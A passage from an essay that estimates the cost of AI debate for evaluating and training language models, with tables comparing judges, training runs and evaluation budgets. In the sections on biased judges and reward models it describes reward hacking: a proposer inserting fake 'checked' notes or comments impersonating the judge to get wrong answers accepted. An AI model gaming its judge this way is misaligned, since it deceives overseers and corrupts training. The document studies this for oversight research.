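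Training would also take longer. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that generating rollouts takes from about half to over 90% of a training step's time when the update waits for them to finish. A critic that writes as much as the proposer would therefore make each step about 1.5 to 1.9 times as long, before counting its share of the weight update.

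Extra training steps can cost more than the critic. A run the size of R1-Zero would cost $430,000 with eight votes per debate and a critic as expensive as the proposer, and $1.7 million if debate also needed four times as many steps. Most of the added cost comes from slower learning, which a cheaper debate format would not fix. A method that kept the two players stable at the normal learning rate could save more than removing the critic's reasoning.

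### Replacing debates with a reward model

A developer can avoid holding a debate for every rollout by training a reward model, which predicts how a judge would score an answer. The developer holds perhaps 50,000 debates, trains the reward model on the verdicts, and uses it to score millions of answers. At 20 cents per debate, the verdicts cost $10,000. With a specialist judge, they cost about $500,000, compared with more than $50 million if a specialist judged 5.3 million debates.

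Developers first made human feedback affordable this way. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, people ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the reward model trained on those rankings did the scoring. Developers still use the method. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA describes using a reward model trained on human preferences throughout reinforcement learning.

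A more cautious approach keeps the debates and replaces only the human judge. Arnesen and colleagues trained a judge model on 1,611 transcripts of debates and consultancies that people had already judged, and the model then judged about 20,000 debates. At $3 each, the human verdicts used for training would have cost about $4,800, while human verdicts on all 20,000 debates would have cost about $60,000. About 10% of the human verdicts were wrong, so some of the model's training data was incorrect.

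Scoring answers without a debate saves much more but loses debate's main protection. A critic can respond to a new trick the first time the proposer tries it, while a reward model has been trained only on answers from earlier versions of the proposer and has no opponent to point out what is new.

DeepSeek ran into this problem with a reward model it had trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which was more helpful. When DeepSeek used it to train a language model, the reward rose while the language model's performance on programming problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, and scored reasoning tasks with rules instead of reward models.

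That limit also removes much of the saving. An AI judge had made at least 264,000 judgements, four for each of the 66,000 pairs, and people or models had labelled another 106,000 answers as safe or unsafe. The reward models scored at most about 205,000 rollouts in the final run, so asking the judge to score each rollout directly would have taken fewer judgements. A reward model saves judgements only when a developer uses it heavily, in one long run or many short ones, and heavy use exposes its flaws.

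As a compromise, a developer could refresh the reward model after each tenth of the run with 5,000 new debates on the current model's answers, for a total of 50,000 again. This would catch some new tricks, but *DeepSeek-R1* warns that retraining takes substantial computing power and complicates the process.

### More debates do not correct a biased judge

Random mistakes by the judge slow training down without changing its direction. If the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, *J* is 0.6. Halving *J* to 0.3 would roughly quadruple the number of debates needed for an equally clear signal, as in an evaluation, but the signal would still favour correct answers.

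A systematic mistake is different, because the model can learn to cause it. Suppose a trick, such as adding a fake note that someone has checked the solution, gets wrong answers accepted 95% of the time. At the start of training, the model is correct half the time and uses the trick in one answer out of a thousand. In an evaluation, the trick would raise the acceptance rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

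We can model training by assuming that each step multiplies the share of each kind of answer by *e*<sup>0.1 × acceptance rate</sup>, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Step | Correct answers | Answers with the trick | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.80 |
| 200 | 96% | 4% | 0.81 |
| 300 | 85% | 15% | 0.82 |
| 400 | 55% | 45% | 0.87 |
| 500 | 22% | 78% | 0.92 |

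The model first learns to answer correctly, because correct answers earn much more than ordinary wrong ones. It then slowly learns the trick, which earns slightly more than answering correctly. The reward rises throughout. Holding more debates per step would make this trend less noisy, and running more steps would let the model learn more of the trick.

Real runs follow a similar pattern. When Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic, the proposer began inserting comments pretending to be the judge or the opponent. About 90% of its answers contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Such tricks spread easily because they work on many questions, while a mathematical method may help with only a few. In a run with a fifth of the problems, the proposer's rewards on those problems rose faster, but its accuracy on new problems was worse.

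In this example, the critic can eliminate the trick without exposing it every time. If the critic lowers the trick's acceptance rate from 95% to 75%, correct answers earn more reward and training phases out the trick. But if the critic's own tricks lower the acceptance rate of correct answers to 70%, the original trick earns more again. Debate works as a training method only while honest answers do better against the critic than dishonest ones, and a developer without an answer key can't easily check whether that is still true.

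*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, published in November 2026, proves that a judge's errors can multiply the number of wrong answers debaters give while learning. In its model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions, propose an answer to each and see the judge's verdict, but never learn the true answer. Let *d* be the number of wrong answers the best deterministic learner gives in the worst case when the judge is always right. If the judge can be wrong in *k* rounds, every learner gives at least on the order of *k* × *d* wrong answers on some problems. A matching result shows that, for any problem with a finite *d*, some randomised strategy keeps the expected number below 16*kd*.

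In standard online learning, where the learner sees a label after each question, the comparable number is only about *k* plus a term that grows with √(*kd*). Suppose *d* is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1,000 of 100,000 debates. Ignoring constant factors, a standard learner would make about 1,100 mistakes, while a debate learner could make 10,000. A judge who is wrong 1% of the time could produce a model that is wrong 10% of the time. Holding a million debates would not lower the model's error rate, because the judge's errors would also grow tenfold, to 10,000.

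The result describes the hardest problems that mathematicians could construct, but real models start with a lot of knowledge, which rules out most of the wrong lessons they could learn. The result also assumes that the two debaters cooperate to learn the truth. Opposing debaters can do worse, even when the judge makes no mistakes. In one example from the same work, opposing debaters may answer wrongly in half of all rounds, however many debates they hold, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake.

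## What else must an evaluation by debate pay for?

A thousand debates between frontier models cost about $200, but that doesn't include getting a good critic or measuring how often the judge is wrong. Together, those can cost far more than the debates. An evaluator who wants to test debate as a training method also has to pay for the training.

### Checking that the critic is good enough

Debate seems to help only when the critic spots wrong answers better than the unaided judge. In the three pairings where Elasky and colleagues found a benefit, the judge's macro-F1 after reading the critique was within 3 points of the critic's. In the other two pairings, the critic scored at most 0.7 points above the unaided judge.

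The gpt-oss judge also worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

An evaluator can't predict this from the general rule that checking is easier than solving. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking answers than at producing them, including the two where debate failed. Elasky and colleagues therefore advise comparing the critic with the judge on the evaluator's own kind of question before relying on debate. If the critic and judge disagree on 20% of answers, detecting a 5-point advantage for the critic takes about 630 questions with known answers, and detecting a 10-point advantage takes about 160. At $10 per trusted answer, the larger test costs $6,300, about 30 times as much as a thousand debates.

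### Searching for stronger arguments

If the critic is too weak, the evaluator can sample many critiques and keep the best. Arcadia Alignment measured how much this helps in its sampling experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per question at bulk prices, or roughly a cent for each of the 52,500 calls. The experiment covered 28 questions, so the total would be about $14,000 if each received the full set.

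Nearly all of that money goes on rebuttals. Without them, a question needs 2,550 calls, or about $25 at the same average price. Judging cost $3 per question, because the judge answered with a single word and the researchers read off the probability of "yes". A judge that reasons before voting would cost $240 per question, assuming eight votes on each of the 50,000 finished debates at the earlier price of 0.06 cents per vote.

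The large pool lets the researchers calculate how a debater would perform if it drew *n* arguments at random and used the one that scored best with the judge. If the pool holds *N* arguments, ranked from 1 for the worst to *N* for the best, the probability of using the argument with rank *r* is

(*r*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup> − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With 50 critiques and *n* = 10, the critic uses the strongest critique 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. The researchers can reuse the same pool to get results for other values of *n*, and they can vary each debater's effort separately.

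On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer more convincing but less accurate. Adding an ordinary critique largely prevented this, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. Results were similar on visual puzzles, except that choosing by the judge's score alone helped. On formal mathematical proofs, a critique helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. The researchers also gave the proposer as many extra reasoning tokens as the longest critique and rebuttal used. Debate did better than this extra reasoning on the programming problems and puzzles, but worse on the proofs.

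In all three domains, choosing the strongest of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one barely changed average accuracy. The pattern was broadly the same on another 30 questions, which the researchers picked at random from those the model sometimes got wrong. They conclude that a critic that simply follows a prompt is enough for most questions. If so, an evaluator can skip the search and save nearly all of the $500.

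But the experiment could not rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. Selecting critiques more strictly makes the result depend on fewer of them, which adds noise, and 28 questions are too few to average out differences between questions. If the benefit of a stronger critic varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, an experiment with 28 questions could reliably detect an average benefit of about 8 points. Detecting a benefit of 3 points would take about 200 questions, which would cost $100,000 with the full set of samples.

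The average also combines very different results. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics improved the result because they could work out an input on which the program failed. On one problem they made it worse, because even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input.

One of the successes shows that a winning critique can contain an error. A program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a tree. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being right after a weak critique and zero after a strong one. In the strong critique, the critic tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length one, for which it gives 6 steps, and stated that the correct answer was 4. The correct answer is 5, so the program was wrong, but the critic had also made an arithmetic error.

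A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post suggests a cheaper way to use extra critiques, which is to average the judge's scores over several ordinary ones instead of picking the harshest. In the comment's comparison, averaging accounted for most of the benefit, and picking the harshest added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. At the frontier rates assumed earlier, each additional critique and its vote cost about 8 cents, so ten critiques of one solution would bring the cost of a question to about 85 cents.

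The researchers switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning to save money. Critics often listed several imaginary flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. Hidden reasoning might therefore make selection more useful, but 10,000 tokens of it before every call would cost about $13,000 per question at the assumed frontier rates. It would be more sensible to pay for reasoning in only a handful of critiques.

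### Training a better critic

Training can change the critic more than sampling can, but it may fail. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models in prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a claim on which the estimator seems badly wrong, and the process repeats until a stronger model checks the last claim. In theory, this stops a dishonest prover from hiding an error in a part of the argument that nobody can check.

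The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, took four days to train for 120 rounds and used 200 gigabytes of graphics memory. If that memory came from three large chips at $2 an hour each, the run cost under $600. The run produced no clear improvement. The estimator's accuracy kept fluctuating, and the prover's average reward stayed close to zero.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what reinforcement learning can learn. Simpler explanations are also possible, because the models were small, the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one, and the stronger model's checks were noisy. The experiment shows that an evaluator can pay for training and still not get a good debater, but it is weak evidence about larger models.

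Kenton and colleagues used known answers to train a much more capable critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. An evaluator with enough known answers to train a critic might therefore do better to train a judge, if there is reason to trust that judge on questions without known answers.

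### Finding questions with trusted answers

The evaluator also needs known answers to measure the judge's errors. Such answers are scarcest where debate would be most useful. As Kenton and colleagues note, a developer with reliable answers would use them directly instead of relying on an AI judge.

Good questions are hard to find, even in programming and logic. Elasky and colleagues surveyed existing benchmarks and found that most were either too easy for current models or had unreliable answer keys.

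The earlier estimate of $10 per trusted answer assumes that one specialist can check it in 15 minutes. A difficult research question might take two specialists an hour each, which comes to $200 per answer at $100 an hour. A calibration set with 200 correct and 200 wrong answers would then cost $80,000 if the model is right half the time, and $400,000 if it is right 90% of the time.

An evaluator can save money by manufacturing wrong answers. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, had Claude write a plausible wrong solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems. They told it to remove any stylistic clues to the error. This gives equal numbers of correct and wrong answers without a long search. But a judge may catch invented mistakes more or less often than those a model makes by itself, and the evaluator needs the judge's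 error rate on the latter.

Another option is to measure the judge's errors in a subject with known answers and assume they are the same elsewhere. Results from Elasky and colleagues suggest this is risky. On the same set of logic puzzles, adding one critique lowered the share of wrong answers the Gemini judge accepted by 20.5 percentage points, but raised the share the Opus judge accepted by 8.5 points. The Opus judge still improved overall, because the share of correct answers it accepted rose by 33 points. If two judges can respond so differently to critiques of the same puzzles, an evaluator has little reason to expect error rates to carry over from programming to research plans.

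### Repeating the work for new models and more comparisons

The evaluator must therefore repeat the calibration for each subject, and probably for each new model. With five subjects and four model releases a year, that would mean 20 calibrations a year. If each used 400 trusted answers, the total would be $80,000 a year at $10 per answer, or $1.6 million at $200.

The cost of repeating an evaluation depends on the kind of question. If the answer is a number, or a program with good tests, the evaluator can score every new model automatically with the same answer key or tests. A research plan has no answer key, so specialists have to assess each new model's answers. The evaluator also needs enough wrong answers to measure how often the judge accepts them, so it has to replace questions that improved models rarely get wrong.

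Comparing many versions of debate takes more questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested ten configurations, including four versions of debate and four of consultancy, with five kinds of debater on 100 questions. They scored each configuration by how much better an agent did when arguing for the true answer than for the false one. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37, and the judge alone 1.24. The gap between debate and consultancy is large, but 100 questions are too few to rank the four versions of debate, and the researchers call for more.

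Comparing every pair of ten configurations takes 45 comparisons, and the simplest correction for that many multiplies the number of questions needed by about 2.1. If two configurations lead to different verdicts on 20% of questions, detecting a 3-point difference in the judge's accuracy takes about 1,740 questions for one planned comparison and 3,740 for all 45. Running all ten configurations on 3,740 questions with one kind of debater would cost up to $7,500 at 20 cents a run. Trusted answers to those questions would cost $37,400 at $10 each.

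Researchers often reduce this burden by correcting only within small groups of tests. Elasky and colleagues divided about 30 comparisons into separate groups. Their three main gains remain significant after a correction for the five main comparisons. Under a simple correction for all 30, a gain would count as significant only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 0.17% of the time. The Opus result, at 0.3%, would miss that threshold. The least demanding remedy is to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory.

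### Testing debate training

Testing whether debate training works takes more than one training run, because two runs with the same settings can produce models of different quality. Chance affects the order of the data and the answers the model tries. Judging more debates cannot replace extra runs, since even a million questions put to one trained model give the evaluator only one observation of what the training process produces.

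Kenton and colleagues made three runs without a critic, which differed only in their random seeds, and four with a critic, which also differed in the critic's word limit or instructions. They put the probability that debate had the higher peak accuracy at 99.9%, which corresponds to a gap of about three standard errors. Their calculation treats correlated answers as independent, so the true standard error could be larger. If it is twice as large, the probability falls to about 93%. Both groups of runs used the same questions, which may offset some of the increase in standard error.

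A different test treats each run as one observation. With three runs against four, a 2.1-point gap is statistically significant if the standard deviation between runs is below about 1.1 points. Kenton and colleagues report that the debate runs varied about as much as the runs without a critic, but give no figure.

Other training experiments disagree about how large this variation is. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a guide to reinforcement learning on a small budget, uses a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. For 80% power, the number of runs needed with each method is approximately

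runs per method = 15.7 × *s*² / δ²

where *s* is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the difference to detect, both in percentage points. With *s* = 5, this means 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) also suggests that run-to-run variation matters. There, changing only the seed in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, produced about twice as much variation as the usual error bar allows for.

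Larger reinforcement learning runs look more stable. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) found that results from three seeds varied by less than 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and by about 0.7 to 1 point for a 7-billion-parameter model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), scores from three nearly identical runs with an 8-billion-parameter model differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on tests of 50 to 127 tasks, but the researchers attribute most of this to the tests' small size.

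If a test is too small, enlarging it is cheap, because the evaluator can run the finished model again without any new training. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents which found that detecting a 2-point difference took about 9 repeated evaluation runs, and a 1-point difference about 36.

If we treat Zheng and colleagues' figures as standard deviations, detecting a 2-point gain takes about six runs per method when the standard deviation is 1 point, and about three when it is 0.5 points. These counts are higher than the formula gives, because the formula is too optimistic for such small samples. At the earlier prices for the small Qwen experiment, one run with debate and one without cost $390 together, so the comparison would cost between $1,200 for three pairs and $39,000 for 99. For runs the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, even three pairs would cost about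 $2 million. Debate training may need more repeated runs than ordinary reinforcement learning because its two players can destabilise each other, but nobody has published enough identical debate runs to tell.

Arcadia Alignment's sampling method can help a developer decide which formats are worth training, but it cannot replace the final comparison, because it misses tricks that carry over from one question to another.

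In a subject without an answer key, the evaluator also has to pay specialists to assess the trained models. Suppose they check 2,500 answers from each model, accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the models are right about half the time. Sampling error then adds as much variation as the training does, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs per method. For the small Qwen experiment, the 18 runs needed to compare two methods would cost about $3,500, and checking the 45,000 answers would cost $450,000 at $10 each.

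## Which costs more once everything is counted?

With an AI judge, measuring one model's accuracy costs about 1% as much as the small Qwen training run, and comparing two models costs about 8% as much. But some evaluations cost more than the run, including a search for the strongest arguments and a test of whether debate training works.

| Case | Evaluation | Training | Training ÷ evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
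| AI judge, one model | 1,000 debates, $3.20 | 51,200 debates, $310 | 97 |
| AI judge, two models compared | 7,750 debates, $25 | 51,200 debates, $310 | 12 |
| Specialist judge, small run | 1,000 debates, $10,000 | 51,200 debates, $512,000 | 51 |
| Specialist judge, long run | 1,000 debates, $10,000 | 5.3 million debates, $53 million | 5,300 |
| Specialist verdicts used to train a reward model | 1,000 debates, $10,000 | 33,000 verdicts, $330,000 | 33 |
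| AI judge, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 17,000 | 51,200 debates, $160 | 51,200 debates, $310 | 1.9 |
| Search for strong arguments on 28 questions | 1.47 million model calls, $14,000 | 307,200 model calls, $310 | 0.02 |
| Test of debate training | 12 training runs, $2,300 | 1 training run, $310 | 0.13 |

The AI-judged debates use Qwen3-30B and one vote. At the earlier prices, each costs 0.32 cents in an evaluation and 0.60 cents in training, where the developer also pays to compute the gradient. Excluding the judge's cost, 1,000 debates cost $2.60, the comparison costs $20, and the run costs $250 by the team's own figure. The comparison uses 3,880 questions, enough to detect a 3-point difference if the judge is always right.

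When a specialist charges $10 per verdict, the debaters add little to the total cost. Collecting 33,000 verdicts to train a reward model, one for each prompt in InstructGPT's training, costs $330,000, excluding the compute for training and using the model. That is about a third less than having specialists judge the small run, and less than 1% of the cost of having them judge 5.3 million debates.

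The rare-failure evaluation assumes that the judge is perfect and finds no failures. If the judge instead flags 90% of bad answers and 5% of good ones, the same 51,200 debates are far less informative. Even if the evaluator knows both error rates exactly and the model never fails, the lowest failure rate they have an 80% chance of ruling out is about 1 in 350.

Arcadia Alignment used a more expensive model than Qwen3-30B, which partly explains the difference in cost. But the search also makes nearly five times as many calls as the training run. At Qwen3-30B's prices, those calls would still cost about $620, twice as much as the training run. The number of calls grows exponentially with the length of the debate. One more turn, with 20 replies to each rebuttal, would add a million calls per question, or about $10,000 at a cent each.

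The test of debate training assumes six runs with debate and six without.

### Where evaluation overtakes training

An evaluator can hold about 97,000 debates for the price of the Qwen training run, because evaluation doesn't require computing gradients. The table shows which goals would require an evaluation that large.

| Evaluation | Costs as much as the Qwen run at |
|---|---|
| One model's accuracy, perfect judge | a margin of 0.3 points |
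| One model's accuracy, judge with *J* = 0.6 | a margin of 0.5 points |
| One model's accuracy, judge with *J* = 0.2 | a margin of 1.6 points |
| Difference between two models, perfect judge | a difference of 0.85 points |
| Rare failures, perfect judge | a failure rate of 1 in 32,000 |
| Rare failures, judge who flags 5% of good answers and 90% of bad ones | a failure rate of 1 in 480 |
| 1,000 debates on each saved version of a model | 97 versions |

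Few evaluators need to know a model's accuracy to within 0.3 points. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 480 is a much more ordinary goal, so an evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour with an unreliable judge could easily spend more than the small training run cost. An evaluator is less likely to spend as much as a longer run would cost. With equally short debates, a training run of 5.3 million debates would cost $32,000, enough to pay for 10 million evaluation debates. That many could rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 3.3 million with a perfect judge, or 1 in 5,000 with the unreliable one.

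When people judge every debate, evaluation and training cost nearly the same per debate, so the evaluation becomes more expensive than the small training run at about 51,200 verdicts. Measuring one model's accuracy within 3 points would take about 46,000 verdicts from the individual human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, many of whom began with a false belief. Better judges would make the evaluation much cheaper.

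Evaluating a model repeatedly during training can also be expensive. Running a 1,000-debate evaluation after each of the Qwen run's 100 steps would cost slightly more than the training itself. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives an example from outside debate. The developers of Pythia, a family of research models, released 2,464 saved versions so that others could study how the models learned. Running a standard set of tests on all of them could cost more than the original training.

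Hugging Face also describes The Well, a collection of physics datasets for testing machine learning models. Evaluating one new design means training it 80 times, with five learning rates on each of 16 datasets. Each training run takes 12 hours on an H100 graphics chip, so the full evaluation takes 960 hours and costs about $2,400. Testing debate as a training method also requires repeated training runs, so it too costs more than training a model once.

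### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from 1,000 evaluation debates and the 51,200-debate Qwen run, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Evaluation | Training | Training ÷ evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.20 | $310 | 97 |
| Frontier models at the assumed rates | $200 | $19,400 | 97 |
| Eight votes per debate | $7.50 | $530 | 71 |
| Specialist judge | $10,000 | $512,000 | 51 |
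| Judge with *J* = 0.6 | $9 | $310 | 35 |
| Margin a third as wide | $29 | $310 | 11 |
| Judge with *J* = 0.2 | $80 | $310 | 3.9 |
| Four times as many training steps | $3.20 | $1,240 | 390 |
| 5.3 million training debates | $3.20 | $32,000 | 10,000 |
| Evaluation with 755 trusted answers and 4,000 debates | $7,560 | $310 | 0.04 |

The frontier row assumes that the price of computing the gradient rises as much as every other price. The judge's accuracy changes only the evaluation column because the team chose to train on 51,200 debates while using judges who already made mistakes. A less accurate judge would probably also slow training or ruin it.

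Human work has the largest effect on the total. A specialist judge makes the evaluation about 3,100 times as expensive and the training run about 1,650 times. Paying specialists only for trusted answers has a similar effect on the evaluation, which needs 755 of these answers for a 3-point margin when the AI judge is right 80% of the time and the evaluator combines its verdicts with human labels.

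In the last row, evaluation costs 24 times as much as training, but the training figure leaves out the evaluation a developer needs to find out whether the model improved. The developer would want the same trusted answers for that evaluation. Training and evaluating the model would cost about $7,870, compared with $7,560 for evaluation alone. Skipping training would save only 4% at this scale, because the answers account for almost all of the cost either way.

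The length of the training run affects the ratio most and is the hardest number to predict. Published runs range from tens of thousands of rollouts to many millions. The number of debates an evaluation needs varies less, though an evaluator who wants a margin one-third the size of the baseline's and has a judge with *J* = 0.2 needs about 225 times as many debates. That evaluation would cost $720, more than twice as much as the small training run.

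The specialist's price is also uncertain. tianpan.co's *The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (2026), a post on a personal blog, puts the cost of 600 high-quality human annotations at around $60,000, or $100 each. That is weak evidence for a typical price, but difficult questions could easily cost that much. At $100 per answer, the 755 trusted answers would cost $75,500.

### What developers and evaluators spend

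Published evaluation budgets mostly cover AI agents, which make many model calls on each task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, with 21,730 attempts in total. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks from the same project. *EarlyEval* (2026) takes its costs from a public leaderboard that records the cost of running recent models on software tasks.

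Epoch AI estimated how much developers spend on computing for research and development, which includes training. Its figures for MiniMax, a Chinese developer, come from the company's stock market listing documents. Its figure for Anthropic comes from press reports and is less certain. The table shows how many debates each budget would buy at 20 cents each, the earlier estimate for frontier models with one AI vote.

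| Budget | Amount | Debates at 20 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent on eight benchmarks (median) | $800 | 4,000 |
| One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal with the costliest of three models | over $2,200 | 11,000 |
| One agent on PaperBench, which asks it to replicate 20 research papers | $9,500 | 47,500 |
| Nine models on nine benchmarks | $40,000 | 200,000 |
| The same with eight attempts at every task | $320,000 | 1.6 million |
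| MiniMax, research computing, January to September 2025 | $142 million | 710 million |
| Anthropic, research computing, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 20 billion |

The budget for the first evaluation in the table would pay for 4,000 debates, enough to measure one model's accuracy within 3 points even if the judge has a *J* of only 0.6. A group that can already test agents could therefore afford such an evaluation. With specialist judges, the same $800 would buy about 80 verdicts, and the $40,000 would buy 4,000.

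Costs grow when teams repeat their tests, and a development cycle can involve dozens of evaluation runs, according to *EarlyEval*. Hugging Face estimates that eight attempts at every task cost $320,000, which might add less precision than you would expect for that price. With Miller's illustrative variances, going from one attempt to eight on the same tasks reduces the smallest detectable difference between two models by only about 41%.

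Evaluators can cut some of these costs. Hugging Face reports that researchers have shrunk fixed question sets by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, using only tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts reduces the work by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. But a ranking on selected tasks doesn't show how often a model is right on ordinary ones. Nobody has shown, either, that the same selection works when a fallible judge replaces the answer key.

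Developers spend on a larger scale. According to Hugging Face, training a frontier language model costs $50 million to $100 million, and the cost of evaluating it still seems negligible by comparison. Training on 5.3 million short frontier debates would cost about $2 million at the assumed list prices, or 1.4% of what MiniMax spent on research computing over those nine months. The company might well accept that cost if debate worked. Specialist verdicts on the same debates would cost $53 million, more than the $48 million MiniMax spent on its entire staff in the same period.

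Long agent transcripts would make even AI-judged training expensive. If the critic, proposer and judge each read a million-token transcript once, at a total of $15 per debate, 5.3 million debates would cost about $80 million before the cost of computing the gradient. That would be more than half of MiniMax's research computing budget and about 2% of Anthropic's.

The largest budgets have continued to grow. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is more than the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates the company spent on training models and serving customers in all of 2025. The 2026 figure covers more than training. R&D World puts Anthropic's total research and development spending for the same half-year at $9.74 billion.

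Outside evaluators have limits that more money might not remove. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage. Holding 51,200 debates in five days takes about 43 debater calls a minute, day and night, which such a cap may not allow. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives limited capacity as a reason METR may measure new models late or skip them.

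Some test questions also cost far more than any debate about them. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. An evaluator who bought thirty would spend $1.5 million to $3 million and have little reason to save 20 cents on a debate.

### What happens when computing gets cheaper

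If computing becomes ten times cheaper, an AI-judged evaluation and an AI-judged training run both cost a tenth as much, and the ratio between them stays the same. Human work doesn't get cheaper when computing does. The costs in the table are for frontier models at the assumed rates.

| Bill | Now | Computing ten times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 evaluation debates | $200 | $20 |
| 51,200 training debates | $19,400 | $1,940 |
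| Evaluation with 4,000 debates and 755 trusted answers | $8,350 | $7,630 |
| Training plus that evaluation | $27,750 | $9,570 |

Paying people makes up 90% of the cost of the evaluation with trusted answers at current prices, and 99% after the price fall. The evaluator could then run more debates and collect fewer trusted answers, but the saving would be small. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, the evaluator would still need about 680 trusted answers, which cost $6,800, even if debates were free and unlimited.

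Cheaper computing therefore makes cost a weaker reason to avoid training. Training plus evaluation costs 3.3 times as much as evaluation alone at the assumed prices, but only 1.3 times as much if computing prices fall tenfold. This assumes the developer doesn't respond with longer debates or more training steps.

Debating with the newest models can also become more expensive. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found costs per task ranging from $0.21 for GPT-5.6 Luna to $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, 2.5 times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol according to Artificial Analysis. The standard frontier debate would cost about 40 cents with Astra and 16 cents with Sol. An evaluator can choose a cheaper judge, but not a cheaper proposer when the proposer is the model being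 evaluated.

Cost depends on the number of tokens as well as their price. Artificial Analysis found that Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same overall score at their highest settings, but Astra generated 27,000 tokens per task and Fable generated 78,000. Each task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. A debate between models that reason at such length would cost more than a dollar.

### The multiplier remains

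Evaluation by debate costs less in total than a training run, but each judgement still costs much more than one without a critic. With Qwen3-30B, generating an answer and showing it directly to the judge costs about 0.095 cents, while a full debate costs 0.32 cents, or 3.3 times as much. The multiplier in training is similar, at 3.8, but debate adds only $2.20 to the cost of 1,000 evaluation questions, compared with $230 for the training run.

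Training can have a second multiplier that evaluation doesn't have. If the lower learning rate and divided batches that Kenton and colleagues used slowed learning proportionally, debate training would need eight times as many debates, and the combined multiplier would be about 30. This estimate is pessimistic because learning rarely slows in exact proportion to the learning rate.

The multiplier matters more when judging makes up much of an evaluation's cost. On PaperBench, the agent's work costs about $8,000. According to Hugging Face, grading it costs $1,320 with o3-mini as the judge, and would cost about $16,600 with the more expensive o1. If debate made the grading five times as expensive, the total would rise from about $9,300 to $14,600 with o3-mini, and from about $24,600 to $91,000 with o1.

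Debate could also nearly double the price of an agent evaluation. The agent logs published by Kapoor and Stroebl contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. If a critic, a defender and a judge each read all of them once at $5 per million tokens, that would cost $37,500, nearly as much as the $40,000 spent on the original evaluation. The real cost would probably be lower, because the logs repeat earlier work whenever an agent rereads it, and the debaters wouldn't need every copy. Many of these benchmarks also have automatic checks, so an evaluator could use debates only for tasks without them.
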